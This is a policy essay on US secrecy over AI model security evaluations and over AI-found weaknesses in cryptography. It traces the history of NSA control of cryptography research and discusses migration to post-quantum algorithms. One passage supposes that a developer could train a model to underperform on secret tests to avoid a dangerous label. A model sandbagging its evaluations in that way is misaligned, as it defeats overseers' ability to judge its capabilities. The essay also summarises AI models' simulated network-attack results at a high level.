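| Voluntary framework | Unpublished, but not classified by the order | News reports and 132 mostly redacted pages of related records |
| CAISI's tests of American models | Mostly unpublished; some may be classified | Two reports from 2024 and some comparisons with Chinese models |
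| CAISI's tests of Chinese models | Often published | At least six reports |

### The government's reasons

Gizmodo's account of the *Journal* story links the halt in publishing to officials' growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a public reply that didn't explain the halt, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

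Agencies have good reason to keep the benchmark's test questions secret for as long as they use them. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Tech Policy Press), Hickok (2026) opposes the secrecy but accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to do badly enough on them to avoid the label.

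The reasons for secrecy are weaker for the scores, which don't give a criminal the model or the attack. The British institute published its results for Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still restricting access, so defenders learned what was coming before most attackers could use it. American officials could also publish each score without the questions, after giving the developer time to fix any dangerous weakness.

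Companies might be less willing to submit unreleased models if their rivals could read the results, so the order promises confidentiality and protection for intellectual property. This concern justifies withholding the results until the company releases the model, but it doesn't explain why they should stay secret afterward.

None of these arguments justifies withholding the whole framework. Hospital security staff could safely know how a company applies for a review, how long the review takes and how officials choose trusted partners. If the framework also describes particular attacks, officials could redact those passages.

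### The critics and their proposed repairs

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complains that outsiders can't judge "the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" or see who helped shape the framework. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, worries about corruption, because a secret process could let officials favor some companies and punish others.

Hickok, who leads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, compares the program with drug approval and car safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and outsiders can eventually examine the records. She points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, and objects that it leaves no way to obtain the benchmark or results through freedom of information requests. The order doesn't rule out such requests, though the exemption for classified information would probably block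 a request for the benchmark. Protect Democracy's experience suggests that requests for unclassified parts of the program may have little more success.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) interprets the order as letting the NSA director set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsiders to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the tests. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

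This would probably catch technical errors without exposing the test questions. It would do less about official bias, because the centers depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Software maintainers still wouldn't learn what the tests had found unless the government agreed to release a summary.

Liu also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A small water utility could then see whether it qualified and what it needed to improve. Publishing these criteria would help attackers very little and could help civilian defenders more than releasing the benchmark would.

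### What defenders have lost

Budd's letter gives the clearest example of how people could use CAISI's reports. CAISI found serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, so developers and businesses could choose safer ones. This is a sensible use of a public evaluation, although Budd doesn't name a business that changed its plans.

The Kimi K3 report gave defenders a timely warning about the model's abilities. CAISI and the British institute published their findings on July 23, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by July 27. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

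The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network if somebody directed it and gave it a way in. They also warned that their simulated network had no active defenders and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. A small hospital's security officer could reasonably use these findings to ask for money for better monitoring, without knowing any of the attack's 32 steps.

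The report is less helpful to someone choosing an American model. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, but NIST doesn't name them alongside that figure. It also reports that the two most capable models finished the attack in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, but doesn't identify either in the text. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published days earlier, had named GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 when comparing their abilities with GLM-5.2's.

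A utility would like to know which model is best at finding flaws in its own software. A bank might want to know whether an American model's safeguards hold up against a skilled attacker. They can consult British tests, academic benchmarks and AI companies' own reports, but the companies have an interest in looking good, and other testers may not have CAISI's access to unreleased models.

This evidence shows that information is missing, but it doesn't show that any attack succeeded because of the halt. Neither Budd nor Khanna identifies a hospital, utility or company that suffered such an attack. The harm would be hard to trace, since a victim rarely knows which unpublished report would have helped. The claim that the halt has made civilian systems less safe is plausible but so far unproven. The government also hasn't publicly shown that any of CAISI's earlier reports helped an attacker.

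### Trusted partners and Gold Eagle

The order may also give some defenders new tools. It directs CISA to help state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators get AI security tools. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and allows for access to covered frontier models "where appropriate". For a hospital with one security officer, a tool that finds weaknesses and helps repair them would be far more useful than a report on how well the tool scored.

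The best evidence for the value of early access predates the order. Anthropic had already shared Mythos Preview with about 150 organizations when Trump signed the order, so the flaws they found can't be credited to the government's program. But their success shows why the choice of partners matters, because organizations without access had to wait for others to find and fix flaws in the software they used.

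The order also doesn't specifically require the NSA to tell maintainers about serious software flaws it finds using a model during its first 30 days of access. The decision whether to tell them would presumably go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

A new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, could help maintainers more directly. Under the order, the Treasury had 30 days to set it up with the AI industry and infrastructure operators, after consulting the NSA and others. Its tasks are to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. A competent clearinghouse could save maintainers a lot of work by weeding out duplicate reports.

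The Congressional Research Service thinks the clearinghouse could strengthen defenses if it gives operators timely information they can act on. But the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. A collection of unpatched flaws and sensitive model details would also attract attackers. The order doesn't require anyone to publish how many flaws Gold Eagle confirms or how long maintainers take to fix them. Publishing those figures after the patches came out would reveal nothing an attacker could use, and would let hospitals and utilities see whether the clearinghouse was working.

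## Cryptography research and the NSA, from the 1970s to December 2026

A clearinghouse like Gold Eagle can help people patch faulty programs, but a patch can't fix a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption. In 2026 AI models found such weaknesses, and the NSA, which also protects the government's own communications, reportedly asked AI companies to stop looking for more. The agency has tried to influence civilian cryptography research since the 1970s, and its earlier attempts are evidence of what such secrecy can achieve.

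### What public-key encryption protects

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank need a shared secret key, which they don't yet have. Public-key encryption lets them agree on one over a line that anyone can tap. It relies on pairs of numbers, one public and one private, and an attacker would need an impractically long time to work out the private number from the public one. Phones and computers use a related method, the digital signature, to check that a software update comes from its manufacturer. Paoletto also mentions private calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and power grids in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

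Most systems use either RSA, whose security probably depends on how hard it is to factor very large numbers, or elliptic curves, which give similar protection with shorter keys. The best publicly known attack on a well-chosen 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. At that speed, an attack that needed only 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks, and one that needed 2¹¹⁰ steps would take about 40 million years. Cryptographers would call the curve "broken" in either case, so readers can tell little about the danger from that word alone.

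A mathematical weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, however carefully the program was written. Maintainers can correct a software bug in their own program, but a mathematical weakness requires engineers to replace the algorithm, and a connection is safe only when both ends support the new one. Some devices check updates with an algorithm built into the hardware, and the NSA warns that their owners may have to buy new equipment.

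Migration also can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this risk as an inequality, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years migration takes, and z is the number of years until an attacker can break the old algorithm. If x + y is greater than z, an attacker will be able to read some of the data while it must still be secret. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs three years to migrate is safe only if attackers lack a working method for 23 years. Keeping the method secret may increase z, but the hospital can't start migrating until someone tells it that it needs to.

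A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. NIST therefore ran an open, multiyear process to choose "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics, and released the first standards in 2024.

### What British and American agencies kept secret

James Ellis of the British code-breaking agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all this secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea and essentially Williamson's method. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT independently invented Cocks's method, which became known as RSA. GCHQ revealed its earlier work only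 in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

These secrets lasted two to six years before outside researchers discovered the same methods independently. GCHQ gained little from the delay because it made hardly any use of the methods in that time. The public probably lost little too, since few civilians had computers to connect.

By 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher for civilian use had discovered a powerful new attack on ciphers of that type. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ slightly, then uses the differences between the encrypted versions to work out the key. IBM strengthened its cipher against the attack. After discussions, IBM and the NSA kept the attack secret. The government adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. In 1990, two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the attack under the name differential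 cryptanalysis. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed in a 1994 article that IBM had known about it all along.

Differential cryptanalysis is probably the best historical case for secrecy in cryptography. The attack stayed secret for about 16 years, and during that time DES protected the banks that used it, even though they had never heard of the attack. But designers elsewhere didn't know to defend against it. FEAL, a cipher Japanese engineers published in 1987, did badly when Biham and Shamir tried the attack on it.

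The secrecy also made people distrust a good design. Outsiders knew the NSA had influenced DES but not why, and many suspected a hidden weakness. They had some reason to, because the agency had also pushed for a shorter key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a DES key in under three days.

### Prepublication review and export controls

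In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might violate export law. Hellman presented his students' work himself to spare them the legal risk. The next year, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew the order after protests.

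The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended a trial of voluntary review in which researchers would send the NSA their cryptography manuscripts before publication. The agency would quickly ask for any changes it wanted and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee would consider disputes, but an author could still publish against the agency's wishes. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because he opposed any restraint on private cryptography research.

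The NSA objected to few of the papers it received. Many researchers tolerated the system because it was fast and they could ignore the NSA's advice, but because they could ignore it, the system couldn't keep much secret. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups.

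In the 1990s the government relied mainly on export controls. American companies generally had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad, often to a 40-bit key, which has only about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a researcher in France used about 120 computers to find one such key in eight days. By the time the government relaxed the rules around 2000, Bernstein's lawsuit had challenged them in court and foreign companies were selling strong encryption.

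The weakened encryption stayed in use after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could make many browsers and websites use the old export-grade RSA keys, then break those keys for about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable. Most of these sites had been set up long after the government gave up the controls, but they ran software in which programmers had left the old options.

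### The findings of 2026 and the warning of December 2

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the latest weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. The companies said that the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both had promptly told the government. They haven't said exactly when they found the weaknesses or whether they found the same one.

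Three days earlier, on December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director had announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms, because adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms at risk.

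Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call that day. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, later confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid" but posed no immediate threat (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

People outside these organizations can't tell whether the NSA already knew. Soghoian points out that if it had found the weaknesses earlier and kept them for spying, disclosing them then could have spared civilians a rushed and expensive migration. The history of DES shows that the agency can keep such a secret for many years, but isn't evidence that it did so this time. Whitehouse's word "new" suggests that it didn't, although an official protecting a secret might say the same thing. Soghoian also thinks the Vulnerabilities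 Equities Process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If he is right, no board has to consider whether the NSA should disclose such an attack.

### The reported pause and the proposed restrictions

What the government asked the companies to do is less certain, because nearly all the reporting relies on unnamed sources. VandeHei reports that private discussions began in the summer. At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

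VandeHei couldn't establish whether every company complied, but Reuters' sources said all three did. One source said Anthropic paused in October, and the sources said Google largely stopped in November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026, carrying the Reuters story of December 6).

The same story describes rules that the NSA has shown to the companies:

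- AI company staff might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA might get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.
- Companies might have to limit commercial customers' ability to search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters couldn't determine whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA still wasn't saying on December 8 whether it had requested a pause.

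| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| AI companies found real weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Anthropic, OpenAI, US agencies and a British official, all on the record |
| The weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves | Outside experts' inferences and an unnamed source |
| The NSA asked for a pause, and companies complied | Unnamed sources; the NSA hasn't confirmed it |
| The NSA is considering clearances and a first look | Two unnamed sources |
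| Anthropic and OpenAI are limiting what customers can do | Both companies, on the record |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role on a December 6 podcast. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and encryption something of a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. He thought officials were right to decide how companies do this research and who sees the results. He has a point, since a working attack could expose military communications as well as bank accounts. But the NSA also benefits from weaknesses in other people's encryption, so it is an awkward choice to decide alone when civilians should hear about them.

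Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that other companies and independent experts also argue that controls would harm national security. Anthropic and OpenAI made a milder version of this argument in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

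One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some people put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison is a little misleading, because a company that pauses cryptography research can keep improving its models. But a rival with a slightly weaker model could still overtake it in cryptography, particularly if progress in the mathematics depends more on patience than on raw ability.

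The other source said that officials might classify the work of foreign cryptographers, who could then no longer read it themselves. Something similar happened in 1987, when the Patent Office, at the Army's request, put a secrecy order on a method of proving identity that three Israeli researchers had invented. The researchers had already described it at conferences, and the government soon withdrew the order.

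The proposed first look resembles the review of the 1980s, and with a short deadline it might do little harm. A clearance requirement would be much more restrictive, since the 1981 system left uncleared and foreign researchers free to work. It might also work better than the older controls did, at least for a while, because only a few companies have the most capable models in 2026, whereas talented researchers in 1981 could compete with the NSA without special equipment. But two of those companies had already found weaknesses independently, so rediscovery is still a problem.

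### What defenders can do with an unnamed weakness

Engineers can do a lot to follow the NSA's guidance even though it doesn't name a weak algorithm. They can list every place where their systems use public-key cryptography, decide which data must stay secret longest, and move the connections that carry it to new algorithms first. They can also buy equipment with "cryptographic agility", which lets owners change the algorithm later without replacing the device. Many web connections can already use a hybrid method that combines an old algorithm with a post-quantum one, so an attacker has to break both.

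Engineers disagree about what else the guidance means. In it, the NSA told operators to look particularly for algorithms that its approved lists leave out. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, gave several reasons:

- The list covers the common 256-bit curves but leaves out RSA and the larger curve P-384, which the NSA accepts as stopgaps.
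- It also includes a more specialized type of cryptography that usually relies on curves of about the same size.
- The agency announced no progress in quantum computers, so the new attack presumably runs on ordinary ones.
- The NSA now allows a popular hybrid method that it had previously advised against, which suggests that it is in a hurry.

In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Ryan Hurst (2026) is less confident. The agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same choices with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each family, so leaving another out doesn't mean it is weak. Valsorda's other clues, especially the change of policy on hybrids, still make his conclusion plausible. According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier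 also heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense.

Other advice conflicted with the NSA's. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the government had briefed his company but he couldn't share all the details. He told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A water utility engineer who followed Prince would try to get rid of RSA quickly, while one who followed the NSA might keep large RSA keys temporarily. If RSA is sound, the first engineer could spend scarce money on the wrong equipment.

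The utility might also have followed the NSA's earlier advice. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalls that in 2005 the agency encouraged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015, it told those who hadn't moved to wait for quantum-resistant algorithms. If Valsorda is right, some organizations that ignored the 2005 advice may now be safer than those that chose a 256-bit curve.

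Not everyone needs to migrate equally quickly. Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to protect for 75 years or more, while few people will care about their shopping records by then. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed migration that costs more than a planned one and breaks important systems. This risk is serious for hospitals, where a badly tested update could interrupt care before an attacker had decrypted any records. A more precise warning would help hospitals decide how much disruption to accept.

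### Two findings that companies announced openly

In early November, Google DeepMind announced two other AI discoveries, both weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA that its AI agents had found within weeks with guidance from human experts. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026), one bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk.

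DeepMind could name this target with little risk, because NIST had told federal agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit RSA keys by the end of 2013. An administrator who read the announcement could search for keys of that length and replace them with longer ones. Equipment that can't use longer keys remains a problem, but its owner at least knows which equipment is affected. Naming 256-bit elliptic curves would have caused more alarm and left more systems exposed, because they are among the most widely used public-key methods on the internet.

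On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. It had already shared the results with the government and outside cryptographers, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Those cryptographers, members of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical.

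The publication still caused some needless alarm, but other experts could read the papers and correct the exaggerations within days, which they couldn't do for the undisclosed discoveries. Defenders also learned that AI laboratories had been examining the new standards and that this was the worst attack they had found, which gave Valsorda some comfort.

The pause may leave less for a spy to steal, but it also stops some of the best available tests of the algorithms that everyone is supposed to adopt. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's urgency because those algorithms are relatively new. If they have a serious flaw, engineers would rather find it before installing the algorithms everywhere. Officials could reduce this risk by letting the laboratories keep testing the new standards while limiting work on practical attacks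 against older algorithms.

### What more detail would give each side

The government could reveal the name of the affected algorithm, the approximate cost of an attack, or the method itself. The name would help defenders most. A maker of electricity meters could avoid ordering a million chips with the wrong curve built in, and the water utility could decide whether to replace its RSA equipment this year. Attackers would also learn where to look, which might save a rival laboratory some time, but only a few algorithms protect most of the internet, and a rival with a capable model could try them all. Anyone can already read Valsorda's analysis, so if he guessed right, attackers would learn little from confirmation. If he guessed wrong, defenders may be replacing the wrong thing first.

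The approximate number of steps an attack takes would show how urgent the problem is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the new method reduces an attack on a 256-bit curve from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁸⁰. A wealthy government might manage that, so an embassy should change its systems immediately, while a small shop would probably have more time. If the method reduces the exponent in the same proportion for larger curves, an attack on P-384, the NSA's stopgap, falls from 2¹⁹² steps to 2¹²⁰, and P-384 remains safe. Cleared experts could publish the real figures as a range without explaining the mathematics. Rivals would also learn from the range how powerful a method they were looking for, which is a reason to keep the range broad.

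Revealing the method would help attackers far more directly. They could use or improve it, while most hospitals and utilities could only migrate. But academic cryptographers have a good reason to see it, because they could check whether it extends to RSA or P-384. A small international group could do that privately, much as the Cryptography Incident Review Group examined the lattice result. Requiring members to hold American clearances would exclude many of the best candidates.

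The episode therefore supports delaying publication of the method more than it supports classifying everything about the discovery. Officials were right to issue a warning before publishing an attack, and VandeHei reports that the NSA issued this one sooner than even the companies expected. The warning evidently had some effect, since Google and Mozilla sped up their migrations within days. Naming the algorithm in the same warning would probably have done more good than harm.

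The delay also needs an end date. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Federal deadlines for the most important government systems are 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures, and agencies have until 2035 to finish everything else. Keeping the method secret until the last old device is gone could mean waiting nine years or more, during which other researchers would very likely find it. Neither the companies nor the government has publicly set a date for releasing it. They could start by reviewing the decision with outside cryptographers in mid-2027.
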